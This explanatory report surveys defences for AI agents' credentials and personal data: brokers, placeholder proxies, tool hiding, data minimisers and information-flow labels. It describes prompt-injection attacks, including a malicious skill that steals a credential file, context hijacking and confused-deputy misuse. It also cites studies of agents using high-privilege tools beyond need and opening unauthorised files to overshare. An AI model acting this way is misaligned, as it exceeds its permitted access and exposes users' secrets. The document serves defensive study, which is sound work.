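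A second skill, weather-data-fetcher, was malicious. It was presented as a weather forecast tool, but its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker's web address. The key never entered the model's context. Keeping keys out of the context is not enough if they are stored on the machine where the agent's code runs. Keeping the key in a broker on a separate machine would have left no file to read, and a list of permitted destinations would have blocked the transfer.

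Attackers can often run commands on the agent's machine. Li and colleagues ran an agent with 200 skills their software had flagged, and hid a command in the content the agent read. The command ran with 48.5% of the skills, nearly always in the agent's own command line before the skill had started.

With a broker, the agents on Moltbook would have had no OpenAI keys to share, but the platform could still have leaked the access tokens it issued.

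### One request through a credential broker

Suppose the email assistant has found the date of the office move and is ready to tell Dana. The table shows, step by step, how a typical broker handles its request.

| Step | What happens | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model outputs a call to the sending tool, naming the "work mail" connection, Dana's address and the text | Nothing new; it already has the user's request, the tool list and the messages it found |
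| 2 | The broker checks that this session may use the connection and that the action and recipient are allowed | Nothing, or an error if the check fails |
| 3 | The broker fetches the key from a vault and attaches it | Nothing |
| 4 | The broker sends the request to the mail server over an encrypted connection | Nothing |
| 5 | The broker removes any copy of the key from the server's reply and passes on the rest | "Message sent" |

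The model needs to know only the name of the connection, so a hostile message can't get the mail password out of it.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's own working system of this kind. In an earlier design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container (an isolated environment for running programs) as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them, and an attacker could then have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the credentials to a vault outside the container. When Claude calls an external tool, a proxy takes a token that identifies the session, fetches the right credentials from the vault and contacts the service. The program that runs the agent loop never handles the credentials either.

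That system handles access to code repositories differently. The software uses a repository's token while setting up the sandbox, so that the agent can later download and upload code without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is stored after that. If it is stored in an ordinary Git configuration file, any code in the sandbox could read it.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes "zero-secret" agents, with the token for the AI model kept in one isolated proxy. InfoQ (2026) explains that an agent on a shared machine can read environment variables, configuration files and logs, and that a malicious input could trick it into sending out what it finds. GitHub acknowledges a trade-off with usefulness, since coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and the repository. In healthcare, *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit that found keys in startup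 scripts and settings files. A proxy replaced them, and it also limits how often an agent can make requests, where it can send them and how large they can be.

Independent tests of brokers are scarce. Kenney and colleagues ran 16 security checks on their own company's broker, and it passed them all. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated call to GitHub, but the researchers found no key in its environment variables or in the usual files. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no key either. A connection to another service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. The checks show that the design can work as intended, but they are weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

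### Placeholders

Many programs read keys from environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to them. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how to run such programs without changing them. The variable holds a placeholder, which the program includes in its requests as if it were the key. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts each request and replaces the placeholder with the real key if the destination is on an approved list.

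For custom keys, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only in chosen headers, the part of a web request that normally carries login details. If it also did this in the body of a request, an injected instruction could get the agent to post a placeholder as a comment on an approved site, and the real key would appear in public.

The real key could also come back in a reply, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy searches replies for custom keys, including several encoded forms of them, and masks any it finds. Docker warns that this can fail if a service splits the key across separate fields. Deno, which makes software for running code, has a similar scheme in which each key works only with named websites.

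### Short-lived tokens and logins by the user

A broker can also issue temporary tokens with narrow permissions. If the email assistant hands a search to a second agent, the broker can give that agent a token that allows only searching, expires after a few minutes and works for no other agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a prototype in which each new token's permissions are a subset of the previous token's. The broker signs the token with a secret that only it has, so an agent that deletes a restriction makes the signature invalid. The prototype blocked four attacks that succeeded in the default set-up, including the reuse of a stolen token.

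Narrow tokens limit the damage from a theft, but Anthropic chose not to rely on them alone. To limit a token safely, designers have to predict what a model could do with the access it grants, and that gets harder as models improve.

The user can supply the original secret directly. In the agent program OpenClaw, the agent names the secret it needs and the user types it into a masked prompt. The software writes it straight to the store without passing it through the chat or the model's context. For an ordinary website, the software can pause while the user signs in and then let the agent continue. It should also keep the browser's login cookie from the agent, because the cookie works like a temporary password.

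The alternative is to give agents the passwords and rely on them to recognise fake login pages. Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models this way in *CredLeakBench*, using invented services and accounts. When the user provided a link and asked the agent to sign in, Claude Sonnet 5 gave account details to phishing pages in 19.9% of runs and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 76.7%. Cautious wording from the user cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate by 50.5 percentage points, but also cut its completion rate for genuine logins by 46.9 points.

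Checking the destination worked better. When the researchers supplied the official domain and told the agent to compare it with the link, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more genuine logins. The models most often missed unencrypted connections to the correct domain. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted login details in 90.6% of those cases. Ordinary code can easily require encryption, as Docker's proxy does by adding stored keys only to encrypted requests.

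### The confused deputy

A broker protects the key, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing the access the key gives. In Willison's example of the forwarded password-reset emails, the assistant calls the sending tool, the broker attaches a valid key, and the mail server delivers the emails to the attacker, who never learns the mail password.

This is a case of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. Kenney and colleagues scored threats before and after adding a broker by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated on a five-point scale. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connection with more permissions than it needs fell only from 20 to 15, because a broker does not reduce what a valid key can do. The scores are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but the difference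 between the two threats makes sense.

The broker has to check the recipient and the action as well as the server's address, because the forwarded emails leave through the same server as the note to Dana and would pass a check of the address alone. Kenney and colleagues recommend that program code do this checking outside the model, and that a person approve transfers, deletions and publications.

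An agent with open network access can also send out private mail it has read, without needing a key to do so. The firm Pluto Security tested Anthropic's system and found that its network controls worked well but allowed full internet access by default. Deno's sandbox is also open by default. A list of permitted destinations closes the obvious routes. Blocking the private data itself at a tool that sends data out is a task for information-flow control.

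### Hiding tools as well as keys

Software can withhold tools from a model just as it withholds keys. An agent answering a question about a calendar might need only a tool that reads the calendar, but choose one that can also open the user's mail and files. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how often this happens. Each of their 544 scenarios offered three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six could do the job. The researchers made calls to the low-privilege tools fail with temporary problems such as connection errors, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a choice as excessive if the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

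Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made it much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after one weaker tool failed and in 35 after two failed. An agent that has seen two tools fail has some reason to doubt the third, so not all of these choices were careless. In a real system, though, a brief network fault could lead an agent to use administrator access that the task doesn't require.

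Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce their unnecessary use of powerful tools. One such method lowered the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. Instructions to prefer weaker tools worked less well once those tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at this behaviour reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%, which still leaves many unnecessary uses.

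*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes a system that hides risky tools from the model until the task requires them. Each tool's description lists the facts it needs and produces, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. At every step, software finds a route from the current state to the goal and shows the model only the tools for the next step. It withholds a risky tool until the required authorisation is present. For example, the sending tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

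The software chooses the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus *λ* times the total risk. Each low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, each medium-risk tool adds 1 and each high-risk tool adds 4. Suppose a one-step route uses a high-risk tool and a four-step route uses only low-risk ones. The scores are 1 + 4*λ* and 4, so the software chooses the four-step route when *λ* is above 0.75. In the experiments, with *λ* at 0.5, the software chose risky shortcuts that it then refused to unlock, and half the tasks requiring authorisation failed. With *λ* at 2, every task succeeded.

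Iyer and Suresh Babu compared this method with simpler ones, using a scripted agent that obeyed any injected instruction that named a visible tool. The agent completed every legitimate task with each method in the table.

| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step, on average | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (about 100) | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 100% |
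| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those needed for the next step, with risk and authorisation checks | 0.18 | 0% |

The 100% in the first row is a worst case, since real models resist many injections. The researchers also tested the last two methods on seven real models. For every model, the rate of dangerous calls fell from 25% with the simpler method to 0% with the other. The 25% was probably identical across models because of the test more than the models themselves. The software forced a model to choose a tool where it could, and the simpler method showed the dangerous tool in a quarter of the tasks.

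The zeros follow almost automatically from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that the software won't run. They also depend on simulated tools, accurate descriptions and a goal given to the software in advance. The protection fails if an attacker can use an email to forge the authorisation. Even when the sending tool is properly unlocked for the note to Dana, an injection might still change the recipient or the text.

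## How can an agent be limited to the personal data a task needs?

Software can limit an agent to the personal data a task needs by selecting that data before the agent communicates with anyone outside. In tests on tidy, made-up profiles, these filters withheld nearly all the data they should have, but also some the task required. Without a filter, even the best current agents share data they shouldn't. A filter does little if the agent can get to the original files another way.

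### Contextual integrity and a medical form

Data minimisation means passing on only the personal data a task needs. To apply it, a designer has to decide which data the task needs and who may receive that data. Many researchers base these decisions on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from, and it doesn't divide facts into private and public.

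Suppose an assistant fills in an intake form for a patient who is about to visit a knee clinic. The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters:

- The sender is the assistant, acting for the patient.
- The recipient is the clinic.
- The subject, meaning the person the information is about, is the patient.
- The type of data is a list of current medicines.
- The terms of transmission are that the clinic will use the list for treatment and keep it confidential.

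An assistant can properly put a patient's list of medicines on a clinic's form, but changing one parameter of this flow can make it improper. The patient's employer should not receive the same list. If the assistant instead disclosed the depression of the patient's sister, which it had read about in an email, she would have had no say. The clinic does not need the patient's divorce papers, and the patient would object if the clinic's terms allowed it to sell the list to advertisers. A fixed set of secret categories can't capture these differences, because medicines belong on the clinic's form but not in a restaurant booking.

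### A filter the outsider can't influence

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, turned this theory into a design with two language models. It works as follows:

1. The user describes the task, such as booking a table at a restaurant.
2. A minimiser model receives the task and all the user's data, and selects the items that are appropriate to share.
3. A second model receives only the task and the selected items, and talks to the restaurant.
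4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the user can decide whether to release it.

An ordinary agent's answer can be written as *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*), where *q* is the outsider's question, *t* is the task and *U* is all the user's data. AirGapAgent's answer is *A*(*q*, *t*, *M*(*t*, *U*)), where the minimiser *M* selects the data the task needs. *M* never receives *q*, so nothing the outsider writes can change which data it selects.

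The design protects against an attack that the researchers call context hijacking, in which the outsider invents a situation where sharing the data would be appropriate. In one example, the outsider claimed that aliens had invaded and that the Earth's safety depended on learning the user's age. A model that relies on its own judgement is especially vulnerable, because almost any personal fact is appropriate to share in some situation.

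The researchers made up 20 user profiles and had agents answer questions about them during everyday tasks. The table gives results for the easier part of the test, which covers 20 kinds of personal data and six tasks. "Useful answers" is the share of proper questions that the agent answered correctly when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Private data withheld, no attack | Private data withheld, under attack | Useful answers |
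|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra alone | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini Ultra with a minimiser | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4 alone | 93.8% | 31.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 with a minimiser | 97.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% |

These models are old, and current ones might well resist the attack involving aliens. The more lasting result is how the filter failed with GPT-4. An attacker couldn't expand the selected data but could extract what was already there, including items that the minimiser should have left out. With Gemini, the filter also lowered the share of useful answers by about ten percentage points. Asking the user might recover some of those answers, but the experiment didn't include that option.

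### Disposable agents and trimmed screens

AirGapAgent's tests covered a single question and answer. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposed AgentSandbox, a design for whole tasks. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outsiders. For each task, a data minimiser passes the necessary facts to a new agent, which does the work and then shuts down. Fixed rules check the temporary agent's messages in both directions, and another filter checks its result before the long-lived agent receives it. An attacker who takes over the temporary agent with a hostile instruction can therefore reach only the data for that task, and the instruction should disappear when the task ends.

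On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, attacks against AgentSandbox succeeded 4.3% of the time on average. Without a defence, the rate ranged from 26.7% on office tasks to 74.3% on chat tasks. When there was no attack, AgentSandbox completed 82.0% of legitimate tasks, against 83.8% for the undefended agent. Zhang and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. It used one fixed style of attack rather than an adaptive one, and it tested the whole design at once. AgentDojo also mostly measures whether an agent obeys a planted command, so the results provide little evidence about whether the minimiser chose the right personal data.

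Agents that operate a computer receive far more than a profile. Many work from an accessibility tree, a structured list of everything on the screen that operating systems provide for screen readers and similar aids. If the user asks for help replying to an email, the tree may also contain a login code from a notification in the corner. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, placed a specialised model on the user's own device to trim the tree before a remote model receives it. This local model gives each element one score from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and another for how necessary it is to the task. The software then applies fixed rules:

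- It removes the element if its necessity is below 1.
- It replaces the element's value with a placeholder if necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5.
- It keeps everything else unchanged.

Training gives extra weight to mistakes about sensitive but irrelevant elements. For an element with sensitivity *s* and necessity *n*, it multiplies the error in the necessity score by 1 + *λ*(*s*/10)(1 − *n*/10), where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. An error on an irrelevant password (*s* = 10, *n* = 0) is multiplied by 1 + *λ*, while an error on a password the task needs (*s* = 10, *n* = 10) is multiplied by 1.

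On 662 test cases from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, Minim kept 12% of the elements. Leakage of irrelevant sensitive data, weighted by sensitivity and length, fell to 10.1% of its unfiltered level. Minim kept 94.9% of the elements crucial to the task and 99.3% of the crucial controls, such as the purchase button at a checkout. General-purpose models prompted to do the same scoring kept 26% to 35% of the elements and leaked two to three times as much. The largest, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, leaked the most.

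These scores measure how many elements were kept, not how many tasks were completed. If a task depended on five elements and each was kept independently 94.9% of the time, all five would be kept only 77% of the time. Losses probably cluster in a few difficult pages, so the real figure could be higher than 77%. Yu and colleagues also assume that the remote model is merely curious and that nobody has planted hostile text on the screen. Their tests covered 27 types of task, and new types would need more labelled examples.

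### Trimming what the agent sends

Software can also remove unnecessary personal data from an agent's tool calls before they are sent. Suppose a user asks for the weather forecast near an oncologist's office at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The weather service needs only the city, but an agent may send it the hospital's name and full address. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 on 20 everyday requests. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls contained unnecessary personal data. When the models were given instructions and examples for minimising such data, the rate was still 36% for GPT-4o, 50% for Claude and 76% for Llama. All three models are now old.

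ToolMinimize rewrites each call before it is sent. It can delete an optional field, replace a precise value with a general one, insert a dummy value, or shorten a number such as a map coordinate. Li and Xu measure the benefit as a reduction in privacy cost, which is the sum of the scores for all unnecessary items in a call. Each score is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4, multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 1 that is higher for less trusted recipients. The hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4 and the street address and postcode 3 each, so sending all three to an unknown weather service has a privacy cost of 10. Sending "New York, NY" has a privacy cost of 0. Over 307 calls by the live models, rewriting cut the privacy cost by 81% to 92%.

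That overstates the protection, because the measure includes only the items that ToolMinimize detects. In its fastest setting, it found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, and everything it missed went out unchanged. Adding a standard tool for recognising names raised this to 73.9%. Like other checks on outgoing messages, ToolMinimize can't stop a private fact from influencing a decision.

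### How much do current agents hold back?

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that received no such help. Their benchmark, AgentCIScope, contains 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and WhatsApp. Each task has a list of facts that the agent will come across but should not pass on to particular people. The agents could read all of these facts. The table shows six of the 12 combinations of agent program and model.

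| Agent program and model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K3 | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
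| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Being good at the task evidently doesn't stop an agent from leaking personal data. The program that runs the model also matters, since the same Claude model leaked data in a larger share of tasks under OpenClaw than under Claude Code, by 11 percentage points.

These results come from a stress test, so leaks should be rarer in everyday use. Guo and colleagues rewrote ordinary requests to encourage oversharing, then kept only the tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenClaw, had leaked something. In one task, a recruiting coordinator wants to email an engineering manager an update on job candidates. The rewritten request asks for a complete email that uses the source's own wording for anything affecting a candidate's standing. GPT-6 Astra included a background-check note about one candidate's criminal record from 2017.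 The manager had no right to that record, though a human assistant given the same request might also have hesitated over whether to include it.

Persistent memory probably makes the problem worse, because a fact shared for one purpose stays available for every later one. The medicines on last month's clinic form could turn up in this month's restaurant booking. Zhang and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to securing agents, and their temporary agents are one answer to it. AgentCIScope doesn't test memory directly, but its repeated runs give some idea of the risk. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of tasks with a leak rose from 49.4% in one run to 68.7% over five. If every run of every task had carried the same independent risk, the second figure would have been about 97%, so the agent must have handled some tasks safely nearly every time. A remembered fact can leak in any later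 task, and some of those tasks will be ones where leaks are likely.

### Why card numbers are safer than preferences

The agents protected some kinds of data much better than others. On average, the 12 agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the US social security numbers they were supposed to protect, compared with 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences.

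Guo and colleagues suggest that agents are more careful with information that people conventionally recognise as sensitive. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible. A card number has a familiar format, and hardly any email should contain one, so a model can do well with a simple rule that ignores the recipient. No such rule works for a guest's preference for a ground-floor room, which hotel staff should probably know but which might reveal a disability to an employer. The agent has to work out who will read the message and what they need the information for, as contextual integrity requires.

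Contextual facts are also harder to separate from the task. A travel summary can omit a card number without anyone noticing, but booking details make up much of it, so an agent trying to be thorough has a reason to include them.

Part of the measured gap between identifiers and contextual facts may come from the benchmark's labels, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. A human annotator who checked a sample of the tasks thought it was fine to share some preferences with hotel staff because it would help them give better service. People are much less likely to disagree about whether to share a social security number.

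### When a form asks for something the user left out

In AgentCIScope, the agent came across private facts while doing its work. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a website gives an agent a reason to look for them. It distinguishes an agent's authorised scope, the sources it is meant to use, from its reachable scope, all the sources it can open. The danger arises when a form asks for information found only in sources the agent can open but is not meant to use.

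For the medical form, the user might give the assistant a short summary of the visit that leaves out an insurance number. The assistant could leave the field blank or ask the user. It could also open the user's full insurance records, which happen to be within reach. Three things can then go wrong in turn:

1. The agent opens files that the user never chose to share.
2. Everything in those files enters its context, including facts that have nothing to do with the missing number.
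3. The form's optional fields carry friendly notes saying that extra detail could save a follow-up call, and the agent fills them in from what it has just read.

The website contains no hidden commands, and the agent is still doing what its user asked, so a prompt injection detector would have nothing to find.

The researchers built local copies of four kinds of website, for job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake, and filled them with made-up data. They tested three agent programs (BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E) with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The six main models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. They ran each available combination ten times per test.

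In the runs where agents completed the form, their average disclosure score was about 37%. The score measures how much they disclosed, not the share of runs with a leak. It combines 36.2% for data about the user with 38.6% for data about other people, such as relatives and referees. For the user's own data, the score is the average of the share of sensitive categories disclosed and those categories' share of the total severity weight. The medical form has five such categories, with weights that add up to 23. An agent that revealed medications and insurance details, each weighted 5, would have disclosed 40% of the categories and 43% of the severity, for a score of about 42%.

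DoBrowser disclosed the most, with scores of 66% to 79% for the user's own data on every site except the job application. Agent-E scored much lower, but mainly because it completed only 10% to 20% of the forms. When the summary was complete and the form made no suggestions, agents finished 83.3% of the tasks with no unauthorised disclosure, so the tasks didn't require oversharing.

Cheong and colleagues call the missing item the primary driver of disclosure. Results on the returns and medical forms fit this well. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed nothing about the user on the returns form when the summary was complete, but had a disclosure score of 58.1% when it wasn't. In the job application, however, three models invented an email address in every run instead of searching for the real one. On the travel form, several models disclosed more when nothing was missing, apparently because they paid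 more attention to the optional fields. The friendly notes alone could also increase disclosure. When agents had all the ordinary files from the start, adding the notes to the returns form raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 2.6% to 91.9%, while three other models stayed at zero.

The experiment's terminology also implies a clearer rule about which files the agent was allowed to open than the prompt gave. The prompt told the agent to "start with" the summary and gave it the address of the page holding the other files, but did not say that those files were off limits. A person given the same instruction might reasonably have opened them to find a missing number, though copying a relative's phone number into an optional box would be harder to excuse.

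### Telling the agent to stay within bounds

The researchers then added explicit limits. In one version of the instructions, they listed the sources the agent could use and the fields it could submit, and told it to leave a field blank if those sources didn't contain the answer. The success rate with these instructions was about 30% across all the tests.

The paper's introduction says that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks, but its detailed results don't support that. Under the strict instructions, agents completed 29.8% of the tasks, and completed 23.3% without disclosing anything improper. The 6.5-point difference means that about 22% of completed tasks involved an improper disclosure. The 77% appears to be the share of all runs that either failed or leaked. Without the instructions, at least 75% of completed tasks involved an improper disclosure, so the instructions reduced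 disclosure considerably more than the 77% figure suggests.

The drop in task success is partly a result of the test's design. By the study's definition, the missing value was in a source that the agent was not supposed to open. An agent that followed the strict instructions perfectly would usually have to leave a required field blank, and the form would reject it. On the travel form, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 entered placeholders such as "N/A" and failed every time. Asking the user would be sensible, but users were assumed to be unavailable during the task.

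Agents also still had access to the sensitive files. On the medical form, the strict version of the instructions eliminated improper disclosure, but agents still opened many of the files, and what they read stayed in their context.

### Checking each field before submission

Cheong and colleagues had more success with a final check. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compared each completed field with the summary the user had provided. If an optional field contained anything that could not have come from the summary, the software cleared it. In tests with three models, this cut the score for the user's own data from 32.4% to 1.2% and the score for other people's data from 43.9% to 1.4%. The success rate stayed at 65%.

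Success could hardly have fallen, because the software never altered a required field. Leaving those fields unaltered is also the method's main weakness. GPT-5.4 sometimes put an employer's name and a job title from other files into the required description of the applicant's experience, and the check let them through. A more serious problem is that the website decides which fields are required. A site's operator could collect an applicant's full work history by making that field mandatory, and the check would not protect anything entered there.

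Asking the user to approve the finished form also comes too late, because the agent has already read the files and the form seems ready to send. Cheong and colleagues argue that people should instead supervise which sources the agent opens.

Removing access is simpler still. Nothing in the paper's main test prevented the agents from opening the sensitive files, although the paper presents its results as evidence that least privilege is not enough. If the assistant could open only the summary, it would have no insurance records to copy. It would still be unable to complete the form, but it could ask for the missing number, as AirGapAgent's fourth step allows. Access is easy to restrict for a folder of documents but harder for an agent working in a browser where the user has already logged in, since the page for requesting a refund may be one click away from every past order.

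### Who decides what is necessary?

The medical form in the GapLeak study shows how much the reported harm depends on the definition of a necessary field. The study treated a field as necessary only if the form required it or the task couldn't succeed without it. Medicines and emergency contacts were optional, so submitting them counted as unauthorised disclosure, though a nurse would probably want both. Agents revealed other people's contact details in almost every completed medical form, even when nothing in the form encouraged it, but many patients would have done the same. Some of what the study counts as harm on this form is ordinary and proper under contextual integrity.

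A model can also approve too much data for sharing, because it can find a reason why almost any fact might be useful. Bagdasarian and colleagues had Gemini Ultra label which facts were appropriate for each task, then checked the labels by hand. The labels allowed an agent to tell a recruiter about the user's holiday preferences, on the grounds that the employer might need certainty when scheduling shifts.

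Guo and colleagues tried to avoid both mistakes by protecting only facts that nearly everyone would agree should not be shared. They asked a model to judge each fact three times in each of three roles, ranging from someone very protective of privacy to someone unconcerned by it. They kept a fact on the protected list only if the model judged sharing it to be wrong in all three roles, and they also checked it against a privacy law or regulation. The annotator still disagreed with or was unsure about some results, such as whether a scholarship committee should receive detailed academic records and whether a bank manager should know what a withdrawal was for.

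ToolMinimize works best when a tool's developer has marked the smallest amount of data the tool needs. It makes sense to rely on the developer of a weather service, who knows that a city is enough. But companies that profit from data have a reason to claim they need more, so Li and Xu's software flags any tool that marks every field as necessary.

Neither the website, the user nor the model is well placed to decide alone what data a task needs. Websites may ask for too much, and users can't predict every field a form will contain. A model can settle the easy cases, such as keeping a passport number out of a film recommendation. For contested cases, such as an emergency contact on a medical form, the software can ask the user before it opens the source of the data. It can't ask often, though, because people who face constant requests tend to approve them without reading.

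### When the minimiser makes mistakes

A minimiser that is a language model makes the same kinds of mistakes as other language models. In the full AirGapAgent test, the Gemini Ultra minimiser correctly left out 90% of private items on average. It did so every time for religious beliefs and sexual orientation, but only 63% of the time for names and 50% for ages. Leaving out a name also does little good if the minimiser passes on an email address that contains it.

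The minimiser depends heavily on a clear task description. When Bagdasarian and colleagues replaced the full description with a broad category such as "healthcare" or "recommendations", the share of private items the minimiser left out fell from 89.6% to 56.9%. It still made no mistakes for a doctor's appointment, which "healthcare" describes fairly well. For film recommendations, the share fell from 94.3% to 34.8%. Real users often give vague instructions, so an assistant may need to ask what the task is before it can decide what to share.

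Removing too much data can make a task fail. When Li and Xu ran 20 rewritten tasks from start to finish, four failed, all because ToolMinimize had removed an address from a request for directions. The address of a rehabilitation clinic is sensitive, but a map service needs it to give directions there. ToolMinimize also makes these changes without consulting the user, who may not find out why the directions were wrong.

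Language models can also be manipulated, and AirGapAgent's protection assumes that the user's data is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a profile of ages and allergies, but a mailbox is full of text written by strangers. If the minimiser reads the whole mailbox to decide which messages are relevant, an attacker's email could influence that decision without reaching the second model. Code that enforces fixed labels on data can't be manipulated this way, but someone still has to assign the labels correctly.

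## How does information-flow control restrict what an agent reads and does?

Information-flow control attaches labels to everything an agent reads, and ordinary program code checks those labels before each tool call. Under a strict policy, an agent that has read a stranger's email can't send mail for the rest of its run, whether or not the email contained an attack. This restriction would make most assistants useless, so recent designs hide the stranger's text from the model that chooses actions and let a second model without tools answer narrow questions about it.

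### Secrecy labels and trust labels

The labels come from military computing. In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula described a system that gave every user a clearance and every file a classification. Users could not open files above their clearance, and a program handling secret files could not write to public ones, because it might copy secrets into them. In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to protect data from corruption instead of disclosure, so that a trusted program could not read untrustworthy data and an untrusted program could not write to trusted files. Biba also described a more lenient version, in which a program may read anything but is then trusted no more than the least trustworthy data it has read. Agents with information-flow control mostly work this way.

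Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model can express both kinds of rule. A lattice is a set of labels with an order, where *a* ⊑ *b* means that data labelled *a* may flow to a place labelled *b*. Any two labels have a join, *a* ⊔ *b*, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data made from two sources gets the join of their labels.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, a design for language model agents that gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public or secret). The four possible combinations form a lattice.

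| Label | What might carry it in an email assistant |
|---|---|
| Trusted, public | The user's request |
| Trusted, secret | A salary table from the firm's payroll system |
| Untrusted, public | A web page |
| Untrusted, secret | A private message from a stranger |

Data may flow from the top row to any other row, and from any row to the bottom one. It can't flow between the two middle rows, because they have no order between them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, write each label as a set of warnings, with U for untrusted and S for secret, so the join of two labels is the two sets merged. An agent that has read the salary table {S} and the web page {U} has the label {U, S}. It then has two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta and lacks only a way to send data out.

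### Labels that list the readers

"Secret" is too blunt for an office, where different people may see different things. A confidentiality label can instead list everyone who is allowed to read the data. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. A summary of both may go only to people who could have read each of them:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

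A summary of both documents can't go to A, who has no right to the second, or to D, who has no right to the first. The summary therefore has a smaller set of permitted readers than either document, which puts its label higher in the lattice because fewer readers means a tighter restriction. Integrity labels can list possible writers in the same way, but their join is the union of the sets. If A, B and C could have edited one document and B, C and D the other, any of the four could have influenced the summary.

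Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of how this can catch a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One from Priya previews the quarterly sales figures, and one from Marco asks about the figures, which he isn't entitled to see yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't let it reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have replied.

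The rule applies regardless of what the reply contains. It would also block a note to Marco about lunch, because the agent wrote it after reading Priya's email. This is a small case of label creep, the spread of restrictive labels to harmless actions.

### The agent loop with labels

The simplest version of the design adds labels to the ordinary agent loop and hides nothing. It works as follows:

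1. The software labels the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and public, and gives the whole context the same label.
2. The model receives the context and outputs a tool call. The software gives the call the context's current label.
3. Policy code compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the rules for that tool. If they break a rule, the tool doesn't run.
4. Otherwise the software runs the tool and labels the result with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data the tool read.
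5. The software adds the result to the context and raises the context's label to the join of its old label and the result's label.
6. The loop returns to step 2, and continues until the model gives its final answer.

Programmers call this taint tracking. The context's label can only rise during a run, because the model receives the earlier text again on every turn.

Step 2 is deliberately crude. If the context contains forty trusted messages and one line from a web page, the software treats every later tool call as untrusted, even if that line had no effect on the model's output. Costa and colleagues chose this rule because nobody can trace exactly how a piece of text affects the output. They mention a more permissive method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that seem to have influenced a response and generates the response again from those alone. The new response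 then has to carry only the labels of those messages. FIDES could use this method, but Costa and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

The check in step 3 uses the email's label, which program code assigned and which nothing an attacker writes in the email can change. The check doesn't involve a model's judgement or a search for suspicious wording.

### Two policies

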